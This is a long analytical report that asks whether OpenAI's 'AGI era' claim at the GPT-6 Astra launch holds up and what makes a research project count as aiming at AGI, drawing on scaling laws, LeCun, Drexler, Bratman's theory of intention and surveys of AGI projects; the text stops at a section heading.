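On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had a commercial interest in the claim because it had a product to sell. Brockman suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). But he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

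Reporters also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report by The New Stack in which he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". ThePrint reports that he also called it a "mission concept" to the Financial Times.

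OpenAI's other leaders had been giving different answers. About a week before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman told TIME that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, chief research officer Mark Chen said OpenAI had come 80% of the way, according to Huxiu. On 1 September, the podcast Sources opened with an interview with Altman, which its trailer had advertised as covering "the path to AGI". Information Age reports that Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in the interview.

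Altman's use of the word had already been inconsistent. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling it "not a super useful term". Fortune (2025) found this retreat striking in a company that had raised billions of dollars on the promise of AGI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra* suggests that Altman dismissed the term when OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' progress. But Gizmodo places the remark in 2026, while Altman made it the week OpenAI launched GPT-5, when he had a new model to promote.

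Brockman and Altman don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can think a word is badly defined and still feel that it now applies. Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch. He said OpenAI had at first expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

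Brockman's claim is too vague to check, and writers covering it used different definitions of AGI. The Next Web paired his remarks with OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's definition, which concerns most economically valuable work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave a version in which AGI must do all such work at least as well as people. Brockman did not commit himself to any of these definitions. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the "AGI era" as a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era from a phone that lacked most of today's features. That is a fair reading, but people will only be able to judge such a claim years later.

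The speakers also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion. Jensen Huang, who wrote that "AGI has arrived" four days after the launch, runs Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI. In *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, called the statements a marketing strategy to attract investment. He may be right about the motive, but that doesn't show that the statements are false.

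### How much paid work can the models do?

The Charter's definition is at least specific enough to check. *Remote Labor Index*, published by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, provides one way to do so. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, data analysis and animation. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work by itself. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's version.

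The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). That was about 11 months before Astra's launch, so the result is poor evidence of what Astra can do. A score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, would have been better evidence, but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials didn't include one.

The index is the best available check on the Charter's definition, but even a high score would not show that a system meets it. A system gets credit for matching the freelancer, which is easier than outperforming one. The projects also exclude manual work and work that needs a continuing relationship with a client, so a system could pass 50% on the index and still be unable to do most jobs. But the index could also understate how many working hours a model could take over, because a 29-hour project is harder than much of what people do for pay, such as answering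 a routine email.

The Charter also requires high autonomy, and the evidence on that is mixed. Huxiu cites the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Astra and found that it could work for days on a single complex job, such as building a website with a walk-in reconstruction of the Library of Alexandria. But Huxiu also reports that Astra can do jobs of up to 12 hours on its own at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker, and only up to 70 minutes at 80%. Huxiu also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco and lost $62,000 in four months, partly because it fell behind on the rent and approved leave too freely.

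The launch evidence therefore doesn't show that Astra met the Charter's definition, but it does show fast progress at operating a computer, which a lot of paid work requires. Franzen reports that Astra scored 72.6% on part of a test called OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous best model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. People who think general-purpose models are a route to AGI can cite gains like these.

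### The case that better models lead to AGI

The oldest argument for this view is that larger models trained on more data keep improving in a predictable way. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University measured a model's loss, which is a number for how badly it predicts the next word. They found that when developers increase model size and data sensibly together, the loss follows a simple rule:

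L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

- L is the loss.
- C is the computation used in training.
- C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their measurements.

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A thousand times the computation reduces it by 29%. With reductions this small, models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to passing university exams. The rule held over many orders of magnitude, which gave companies a reason to spend billions of dollars on the next model before anyone knew what it could do.

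However, the rule predicts only loss, not which abilities a given loss will bring, and no value of L corresponds to AGI. Astra did not produce a clear gain on every broad measure, even though, according to Forlini, it was OpenAI's largest training run by far and the first to use more than 100,000 graphics processors. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that the company's tests during training showed a bigger jump than the one before. But Willison noted at the launch that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, placed Astra level with OpenAI's previous model on its overall index. A general index can miss improvements in particular skills, such as operating a computer.

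In a stronger version of the argument, developers can look for what a model lacks and supply it with further training or software, rather than relying on size alone. Brockman gives the example of memory. He told Stratechery that two years earlier, people would have said models needed to read extremely long inputs at once, but that letting a model write notes in a "scratchpad" and reread them had turned out to go "unreasonably far". He considers it a detail whether memory sits inside the model or in a file beside it.

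Nvidia provided an example in August 2026. Its software solved all 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, according to Franzen. TechRepublic reports that the software used Claude Opus 5, which scores only about 30% without it. Developers can study the public games in advance, so 100% probably overstates how well the system would do on new ones. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can be closer to an ability than its own score implies. It also makes the "AGI era" look less like the work of one model, because another company's model had made a near-perfect score possible a month before Astra's launch, and nobody said then that an AGI era had begun.

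The most ambitious argument is that general-purpose models will themselves find whatever is still missing for AGI. If models can do AI research, they can help build better models, which can do more research. Clark said that earlier models had played a major part in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model. Ledge.ai (2026), in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し*, credited Astra with the research ability of an intern.

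However, supervising a training run is different from inventing a better way to train, and an intern can be useful while working only on questions someone else has chosen. A loop in which models improve their successors without new human ideas would need models that can invent training methods. Neither Clark's remark nor the comparison with an intern shows that Astra can do that.

### The case that AGI needs another method

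In a survey for the March 2025 report *Future of AI Research*, 76% of the AI researchers who answered said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States, ran the survey and received responses from 475 people, about two thirds of them academics.

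That answer deserves less weight now than it did then. At the time, models that work through a problem at length before answering were only a few months old, and no agent had reached 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Because "current approaches" meant those of early 2025, a respondent who thought that models needed better memory and more practice at long tasks could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected the models of 2027 to succeed.

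Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory and left the company in 2025 to pursue his own approach, has a more specific objection. In talks from 2023 onwards he argued that a language model's mistakes compound. Suppose each word it writes has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, and that it never gets back. The chance that an answer of n words stays correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

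If each word has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making the whole answer wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. A system with that error rate could not be relied on for a task that takes a week.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't describe current systems. Agents run the code they write, read the error message and fix the mistake, so they can recover from a wrong step. Huxiu's figures for Astra don't fit the formula either. If errors occurred at a steady rate, a system that completed half of all 12-hour jobs would complete 80% of jobs lasting just under four hours. Huxiu reports that Astra reaches 80% only on jobs of 70 minutes, which suggests that it fails some jobs for reasons other than their length.

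LeCun's positive proposal has held up better than this argument. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed that a machine should learn a world model, an internal picture of how situations change and how its own actions would affect them. A person carrying a full tray through a doorway roughly foresees that the tray will hit the frame and turns sideways, without describing the plan in words or predicting every ripple in the soup. LeCun's design would likewise predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word, then choose the action whose predicted outcome it rates best. He thinks text alone provides too little of this kind of knowledge, though language models may acquire some of it indirectly. Huxiu reports that in ARC's games, Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar environments in a shorthand it invented on the spot and used it to plan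 its moves. LeCun's objection remains unresolved for physical settings such as a kitchen or a building site.

Two pioneers of the old AGI community also judged that something was missing. One of them, Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. It would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason better despite having read far less. This objection is central if AGI means learning efficiency, as it does for Chollet. If AGI means doing most paid work, the objection is about cost, and an employer doesn't care how much data a system was trained on as long as someone else paid for it.

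Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is an odd reason for denying that a system has reached human level, because a system can reach that level without doing anything people can't. The relevant test is whether Astra can do everything Goertzel can, and he didn't claim that it could.

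A better objection is that models lack a creative spark, and several leading figures in the field share a version of it. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, sees invention as the main remaining gap, according to Bauschard. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it would come up with general relativity. Hardly any human could pass that test, so it sets a standard for genius rather than for general intelligence. Models have also begun to produce original results. Huxiu reports that in August 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics, one of which had stood since 1999, and that OpenAI published proofs that a computer can check step by step. People would not question the creativity of a mathematician who did that. Other people had posed these problems, though, and choosing a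 question worth asking may be a separate ability.

The most persuasive reason to think these models fall short of AGI is that they lack lasting learning. Huxiu points out that the notation Astra invents is disposable, because the model can't build on it from one task to the next. A human player who devised a useful shorthand would use it again in the next game.

Whether that gap calls for a different method depends on what counts as different. Suppose a laboratory gives a language model a memory that updates itself every night, and the resulting system meets every definition of AGI. Brockman would say that general-purpose models had led to AGI, while Bach could say of the same system that AGI had needed something language models lacked. Much of the disagreement is about how far a design may change before it stops being the same approach, which no experiment will decide. LeCun's view is easier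 to test, because he expects the central component to be something other than a language model.

### Many services instead of one general agent

Most people on all sides of this argument imagine AGI as one system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating, designing circuits or checking circuits for faults. Together they could cover every task that people want done, although no single system would have general intelligence.

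New tasks keep appearing, which poses a difficulty for a collection of AI services. Drexler answers that building AI systems is itself a task, so the collection can include services that do it. When a hospital needs a tool for a new kind of scan, one service gathers the data, others train and test the tool, and people decide whether to use it. AI research could speed up greatly this way without any machine rewriting itself. Drexler also separates learning from doing. A child who learns medicine grows into a doctor with plans of her own, but a diagnostic tool can come out of a long learning process in the laboratory and then only diagnose.

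Drexler expected broad ability to emerge from a collection of specialized systems. The best argument against him is that companies built general models instead. They found it cheaper to train one model on everything and adapt it than to build a thousand specialized ones from scratch, partly because what a model learns from one subject helps it with others. Customers also like to explain their problem once, to one assistant. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wanted to merge its consumer and business products: "We want to build one AGI, one system, one unified stack."

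Part of Drexler's picture still holds. Current assistants rely on separate tools for some jobs, and developers often give copies of one model separate roles, with one writing code and another reviewing it. The services remain distinct even though the same model performs many of them. Drexler's main point was that society can get the benefits of general AI without giving broad goals to one independent agent. That point doesn't depend on how many models perform the services.

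Drexler's proposal also exposes an ambiguity in OpenAI's Charter, whose definition of AGI refers to "highly autonomous systems" in the plural. A collection of services that did most of the world's paid work might satisfy the definition even if each service was as narrow as a chess engine. That would depend on how "autonomous" is interpreted, because Drexler's services do bounded jobs that people assign.

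### What follows for projects that "aim at AGI"

If Agüera y Arcas is right that general-purpose models are already AGI, the phrase "aiming at AGI" no longer singles anyone out. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and anyone who downloads a capable open model would already have AGI, and a hospital that adapts a chatbot to write discharge letters would be doing applied AGI work. To identify the laboratories with unusual ambitions, an observer would have to ask what level of capability they are aiming for. For example, a team might want a system that outperforms every expert, which many people already call "superintelligence".

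If AGI doesn't exist yet but better general-purpose models lead to it, "aiming at AGI" still describes some projects and not others, although it becomes hard to work on such models without contributing to AGI. A company that only wants a better office assistant would give it memory, longer tasks and control of a computer, and so would a company that wants AGI. Making an existing model cheaper, or more polite in Portuguese, is less clearly a step towards AGI.

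If LeCun is right, OpenAI would still be aiming at AGI when it trains a larger language model, but the training would not bring AGI much nearer. LeCun's own work would, although he dislikes the term because he considers human intelligence specialised too. A label that covered OpenAI's training runs but left out LeCun's laboratory would match what people say they are aiming at, but it would misidentify which research was leading to AGI.

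In the world Drexler describes, perhaps nobody is aiming at AGI. One company sells translation, another sells circuit design, and a third sells tools for building more services. Each can truthfully describe its work as narrow. An observer who examined the projects one at a time would find no AGI research, even as the services together took over most paid work.

The evidence available at Astra's launch best fits the second of these cases, at least under the Charter's definition, because general-purpose models were improving quickly at computer work and nobody had shown that they outperformed people at most paid work. The evidence is much less conclusive about lasting learning, which may still require another method. While that question remains open, an observer can find out what a laboratory is trying to build but can't say with confidence which laboratories are bringing AGI nearer.

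## What makes a research project count as aiming at AGI?

An observer could judge whether a project is aiming at AGI by what its people say, what they are trying to build, or what their results are likely to lead to. These approaches often lead to different conclusions about the same project.

Under the declaration test, a project counts as AGI work if the people working on it say they are trying to build AGI. Under the design test, it counts if the system they are trying to build would meet a definition of AGI, whatever they call it. Under the contribution test, it counts if its results can be expected to bring AGI nearer, whatever anyone intends.

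The declaration test classifies a project by whether its developers say they are aiming at AGI. It relies on the sensible idea that people usually know their own plans better than outsiders do, and it is easy to apply because it doesn't require a definition of AGI. But a company can change its classification just by rewriting its website. It might use the term to attract investors, then drop it when a regulator takes an interest. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that AGI is a contested research space and not a milestone that the "winning" vendor can declare. If a company can't make its product AGI by announcing it, then announcing that its research aims at AGI is some evidence of that aim but not enough to establish it.

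Under the design test, a laboratory can't avoid counting as aiming at AGI just by describing its goal in other words. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, February 2026) rejects AGI as a goal and instead proposes an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. Such a system would come close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is also about learning new skills. A laboratory that set out to build it would fail the declaration test but probably pass the design test. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) is harder to classify because it recommends many cooperating specialised systems over one general model, but keeps AGI as the reference point for how broad their combined ability should be. Whether that plan passes the design test depends on whether the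 collection counts as one system.

The contribution test is the right one for somebody who mainly cares when AGI will arrive, because a discovery has the same effect whatever its discoverer intended. Its weakness is that applying it requires predicting what will lead to AGI. Researchers still disagree about whether larger language models will, so they will also disagree about which projects contribute.

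### Four invented projects

The following projects are imaginary, but each resembles a common kind of AI work.

| Project | Declaration test | Design test | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up tells investors it is building AGI, but all its research goes into a tool that checks building permits | Yes | No, because a permit checker meets no definition of AGI | Hardly at all |
| A company trains the broadest model it can and says it has no interest in AGI | No | Yes, if it also wants human-level performance; breadth alone meets only the loosest definitions | Yes, if models of this kind lead to AGI |
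| A university group develops a way for models to remember what they learned months ago | No | No, because memory is only one part of general intelligence | Yes, because lasting memory is a major gap in current models |
| A team trains a very large model that transcribes speech in 90 languages | No | No, because it only turns speech into text | Slightly, because other developers can train general models on the transcripts |

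A list of AGI projects based on stated aims would include the permit checker and leave out the company with the broad model. For almost any purpose, it should do the opposite. Investors can learn something about the founders' hopes from the start-up's claim, but nothing in the start-up's work depends on those hopes.

The design test and the contribution test give different results for the university group. An engineer who invents a better brake isn't necessarily trying to build a car, even if every carmaker will want the brake. The transcription model's developers could use ten times as much audio and still have a narrow system, because a system can be large without being broad. If another company later used part of the model to improve a general assistant's speech recognition, the model's contribution to AGI would grow, but its developers' aims would not change.

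The choice of test should therefore depend on the question. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar point about definitions of AI, which people may want for building the technology, studying its effects or regulating it. The design test is the best of the three for deciding what a project is *aiming* at, because a declaration is only evidence about the design and a contribution can happen by accident.

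### A team that foresees AGI but doesn't seek it

The design test is hard to apply to a team that expects to build AGI without wanting to. Suppose a company called Deskhand sells AI office assistants. Its chief scientist believes that if customers keep paying for better models, the one it trains in 2030 will meet every definition of AGI. Nobody at Deskhand has any particular use for such a system. They want to sell assistants and think AGI will be a side effect.

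Philosophers distinguish intending a result from merely foreseeing it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes a runner who enters a marathon knowing that it will wear down his sneakers. The runner doesn't normally intend to wear them down. He doesn't look for ways to do it or check during the race whether his soles are wearing down. But if he intends to reach the track by 9 a.m., he has to work out how to get there.

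Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, built a theory of intention on this contrast. In his account, an intention is more than a strong desire because it commits a person to a plan. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* uses the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because he has this intention, he needs to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves a bus or a cab after the meeting. When the time comes, the intention controls what he does. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which summarises this tradition, adds that agents keep track of whether their attempts are succeeding, so Bratman will look for another cab if the first one doesn't come.

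Bratman's best-known example is about two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children inside and terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried about this a lot and decided to go ahead. Bratman thinks only Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, even though both pilots expect them to die.

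The difference would show if somebody evacuated the school the night before. Terror Bomber's plan would fail, so he would have to find out where the children had gone or choose another target. Strategic Bomber would be relieved and bomb the plant as planned.

Philosophers often use this pair of cases to argue about whether killing as a side effect can be more permissible than killing as a means. Bratman was mainly interested in the psychology, not that moral principle, according to a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* challenges the example by supposing that both pilots want to weaken the enemy and both believe that either killing the children or destroying the plant would do it. If they want and believe the same things, where does the difference in intention come from? Di Nucci also notes Bratman's concession that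 Strategic Bomber might bomb a school if he had no other option.

These are good reasons to doubt that Strategic Bomber is the better man, but weaker reasons to doubt that the pilots have different plans. Two people with the same wants and beliefs can choose different ways of getting what they want, and from then on they will solve different problems. Similarly, Deskhand might turn to AGI if its assistants stopped selling. Its willingness to switch would be a reason to watch the company, but wouldn't mean that Deskhand is already aiming at AGI.

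### Budgets, milestones and stopping points

Bratman wrote about people, and this report extends his ideas to AI laboratories. Suppose Deskhand has a rival, Harrow, which sells nearly identical assistants and also expects AGI by 2030. Harrow wants AGI. Each company spends $1 billion a year on research, mostly on training larger models. An outsider who saw only the spending totals couldn't tell the companies apart.

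The difference would show in the problems each company pays people to solve. Both companies' models forget what they learned last month. A simple file of notes is good enough for nearly all customers, so Deskhand leaves the problem alone. Harrow spends $150 million a year on it because the system it wants must be able to keep learning. An advertising firm then offers each company a large sum to use all of its chips for two years. Deskhand compares the offer with what it would earn from assistants. Harrow has a further reason to refuse, since it would lose two years of work towards AGI.

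A company's milestones show which failures it would try to correct. Harrow might require its next model to run a month-long project without help, then change its methods or move staff if the model fails. Deskhand might set targets for subscriptions, errors and cost. It would be pleased if its model unexpectedly completed a month-long project, but it wouldn't reorganise its research department if the model failed.

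The best evidence of a company's aim is probably the point at which it would be satisfied. Suppose an assistant became good enough to do everything customers would pay for. Deskhand would turn to making it cheaper, while Harrow would keep going. Or suppose, in a parallel to evacuating the school, that somebody proved the companies' current methods could produce excellent assistants but never AGI. Deskhand would carry on as before, while Harrow would have to change course.

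A company might also decide to stop short of AGI. If Deskhand's board had a binding rule to end training whenever a model came close to AGI, that would be strong evidence that the company wasn't aiming at it. A rule to pause for safety checks and then continue would not be evidence of this, because Harrow could adopt the same rule.

A company that says it wants AGI only as a means to another goal, such as curing disease, is still aiming at AGI, in the same way that Terror Bomber intends the deaths. The criminal law takes a similar view of means. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

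English law is stricter than Bratman about foresight. As Ashton explains, juries may find that a defendant intended a death or serious injury he didn't want if he knew it was virtually certain, but not if it was merely likely. The standard example is a man who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, proposed refining this test by asking whether the side effect would follow in the ordinary course of events *if the person succeeded* in what he was trying to do.

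This refinement suits research, where success is rarely certain. Deskhand may have only a one-in-five chance of building an assistant that can do any office job without supervision. But if success would almost certainly produce AGI, the low odds are a weak reason to deny that Deskhand is aiming at it. There is then almost no difference between foreseeing AGI and designing it, because the assistant Deskhand wants to build would itself be the AGI it says it doesn't want.

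A laboratory can aim at AGI even if its odds of success are low. An assassin who fires from a great distance and expects to miss still intends to hit the victim. In a stranger case from Bratman, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand. The player tries to hit a target in each game but knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. Bratman thinks the player aims at each target without strictly intending to hit either, since a sensible person doesn't intend two things he knows to be incompatible. A company that pursued both AGI and a cheap specialised product, knowing that it could eventually afford only one, would likewise be aiming at AGI. Philosophers still dispute how aiming and intending are related. Bumpus (2000), in *Aiming and Intending*, discusses Kwong-Loi Shun's opposite claim that people needn't aim at everything they intend.

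Deskhand could truthfully deny that it was aiming at AGI and still be responsible for building it, if it foresaw that it would. Bratman says that if the sneakers were a family heirloom and the runner noticed that he was ruining them, we would say he wore them down intentionally, even though he didn't run in order to do so. The encyclopedia entry *Intention* (2009) describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house, finds out that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. He poisons the people inside intentionally, although their deaths are not part of his plan.

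Outsiders seldom see laboratories' budgets, internal targets or reasons for cancelling a project, so it is hard to tell what they are aiming at. Courts have the same problem with defendants. In a murder trial that Ashton quotes, the judge told the jury that they couldn't look inside a man's head and had to judge his intent "by reference to what he did, what he said and all the circumstances". That is a reasonable way to classify laboratories too. A company's statements are evidence of its aims, but they shouldn't outweigh years of spending in another direction.

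### Organisations, teams and researchers

An organisation, a team and a researcher can have different aims while working on the same model. We can infer the organisation's aim from the decisions of whoever controls its money and can close its projects, and the team's aim from the problems it has been given and the results that would count as success. The researcher may care about neither aim and have taken the job because the pay is good and the office is near home.

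*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* has 16 authors, two of whom, Katherine Heller and Andrew Smart, list Google as their employer. Google owns DeepMind, which wants to build AGI. This does not show that Heller and Smart share that aim, or that Google has given it up because they worked on the paper. The same caution applies to whole laboratories. One survey of AGI projects left out Google Brain, although it belonged to the same company as DeepMind.

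In Bratman's theory, plans coordinate what different people do, which helps to explain how an organisation can direct someone's work towards a goal that the person doesn't have. If Harrow paid the university memory group to continue its experiments, they would become part of a plan to build AGI, even if the group wanted only to publish a good paper on memory. A doctoral student in the group might hope that her work leads to AGI. Her hope becomes an aim when it starts to affect what she does, for instance if she drops an easier project because it would help only with memory for medical records.

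To judge whether research aims at AGI, it is usually most useful to look at the team and the larger plan its work serves. For most purposes, the organisation's aim matters more than the individual's because it determines what happens to the results. But not everyone at an AGI company does AGI research. Some employees maintain its payroll software, for example.

### Can anyone aim at such a vague target?

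Researchers may be unable to aim at AGI if they don't agree on what it is. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is the most developed criticism of AGI as a goal. It describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
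|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about the goal | Journalists and companies write about "AGI" as if everyone meant the same thing |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague ideas lead to claims that nobody can properly test | Researchers describe a model that links objects to their surroundings as having "imagination" |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | People present a political or ethical choice as a technical one | A definition of intelligence never says which abilities are worth having, or why |
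| Goal Lottery | Money, luck or fashion selects the goal | Researchers chase top scores on tests that say little about real use |
| Generality Debt | "It will be general" becomes a reason to put off hard decisions | A paper depends on "generality" but never says which of at least eight meanings it has in mind |
| Normalized Exclusion | Few of the people affected help to choose the goal | Even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of large companies |

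Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. Computing power, for example, could be spread over a range of projects instead of going mostly to AGI. If the field insists on one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting people.

They also consider the opposing view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. They accept that the *Levels of AGI* framework avoids some of the traps, because it separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and they admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids them all. But they argue that people like AGI mainly because it offers the field a single grand vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that the word now carries so much cultural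 baggage that careful definitions won't stop the hype, and that people chasing AGI tend to lose sight of human needs.

The point about hype still holds, since OpenAI announced its "AGI era" without settling on a definition. The argument from plurality is less convincing when applied to a single laboratory. A field can have many goals while one laboratory in it pursues AGI, just as medicine has many goals while one institute works only on malaria. A laboratory can also set a specific target, such as full marks in all ten domains of the cognitive profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is clearer than any target most companies publish.

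Researchers can aim at AGI even if it is a bad goal. The paper's title is a call for researchers to stop treating AGI as their goal, which would make no sense if they couldn't have it as a goal. Goldfeder and colleagues make a related criticism. They say a useful goal must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they think OpenAI's definition fails on assessment because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. They also answer the objection that a badly named goal can still guide a field. In their view, the mistaken belief that humans are general hides how such an AI could be built and tempts researchers merely to imitate people. These are reasons to choose a different goal, but they don't show that nobody is aiming at AGI. Alchemists spent centuries aiming at something infeasible, and Ashton notes that English law accepts that people can intend the impossible, provided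 they think it is possible. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature under any definition, because the abilities it would depend on aren't ready. Researchers who pursue it anyway are still aiming at AGI.

Most plans are also vague at first. Bratman could intend to fly home before he knew how he would reach the airport, and a couple can be trying to buy a house before they have agreed on a town. But if the couple wanted only "somewhere nice", rejected no house and never looked at another listing, it would be hard to say what they were trying to do. The permit-checking start-up is similar, because its talk of AGI gives its engineers no problem to solve and rules nothing out. The objection therefore holds for the start-up but not for Harrow, which can say what its models still lack and is paying people to supply it.

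### Chipmakers and most of machine learning

The contribution test has the opposite problem, because almost everyone passes it. Makers of AI chips bring AGI nearer if anyone does, but so do power companies that supply data centres, developers of popular programming tools and writers of the linear algebra textbooks that engineers studied. A category that includes all of them can't pick out AGI research. The obvious fix is to count only contributions that are large or direct enough.

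*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that would apply regardless of what a developer intends. The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by the computer. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in monitored facilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft would also stop progress before it reaches AGI that could automate AI research.

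A university group with 16 H100 chips could run small experiments on memory indefinitely without reaching these size limits. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, the 16 chips together would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. The transcription team might need approval for a single large run, even though its model can do only one thing. Many expensive projects are general, but size is only a rough guide to whether a project is general.

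A threshold on training computation also gets looser with time because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable every year. The United States had this problem with its 1990s export controls on powerful computers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective.

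A test based on directness would count the memory group's research as aiming at AGI. One way to measure directness is by how much work other people would still have to do before a result became part of an AGI system. A new memory method might go straight into the next model, while a faster chip contributes only after someone designs, trains and tests a model on it. Scher and colleagues also use this idea, with a separate restriction on research that advances towards superintelligence, however little computation it uses. Their plan would not ban chipmakers, but governments would track the chips to find large training runs.

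But deciding which research is direct requires the forecast that the size limit was meant to avoid. A better way to train language models is a direct contribution if larger ones lead to AGI, but not if LeCun is right that the central component must be something else. Directness can also be a poor guide to importance, since one new generation of chips might hasten AGI more than a hundred papers on memory.

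Together, the two limits make the contribution test usable for a regulator, who can watch any project that is very large or very direct and accept some mistakes. But the test still doesn't identify a project's aims. Deskhand and Harrow train models of the same size with the same methods, so they would fall on the same side of any such limit, although only Harrow is trying to build AGI.

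## What did surveys of AGI projects include and leave out?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. Its researchers had to decide which projects counted as aiming at AGI, and they published their reasons for including projects or leaving them out.

Seth Baum counted 45 projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). Earlier surveys had described how notable AGI systems worked, but Baum wanted to know who was building AGI, where and for what purpose. GCRI's *November Newsletter* presented the survey as a guide for managing risk and making policy. The number of projects matters for this because, in one mathematical model of a race to build AGI, the danger grows as more teams take part.

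Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and counted 72 active projects in 37 countries. Nearly all of the increase from Baum's 2017 count of 45 came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 25 projects that Baum had missed, which brought the 2017 total to 70. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 others had started.

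### How the surveys found and sorted projects

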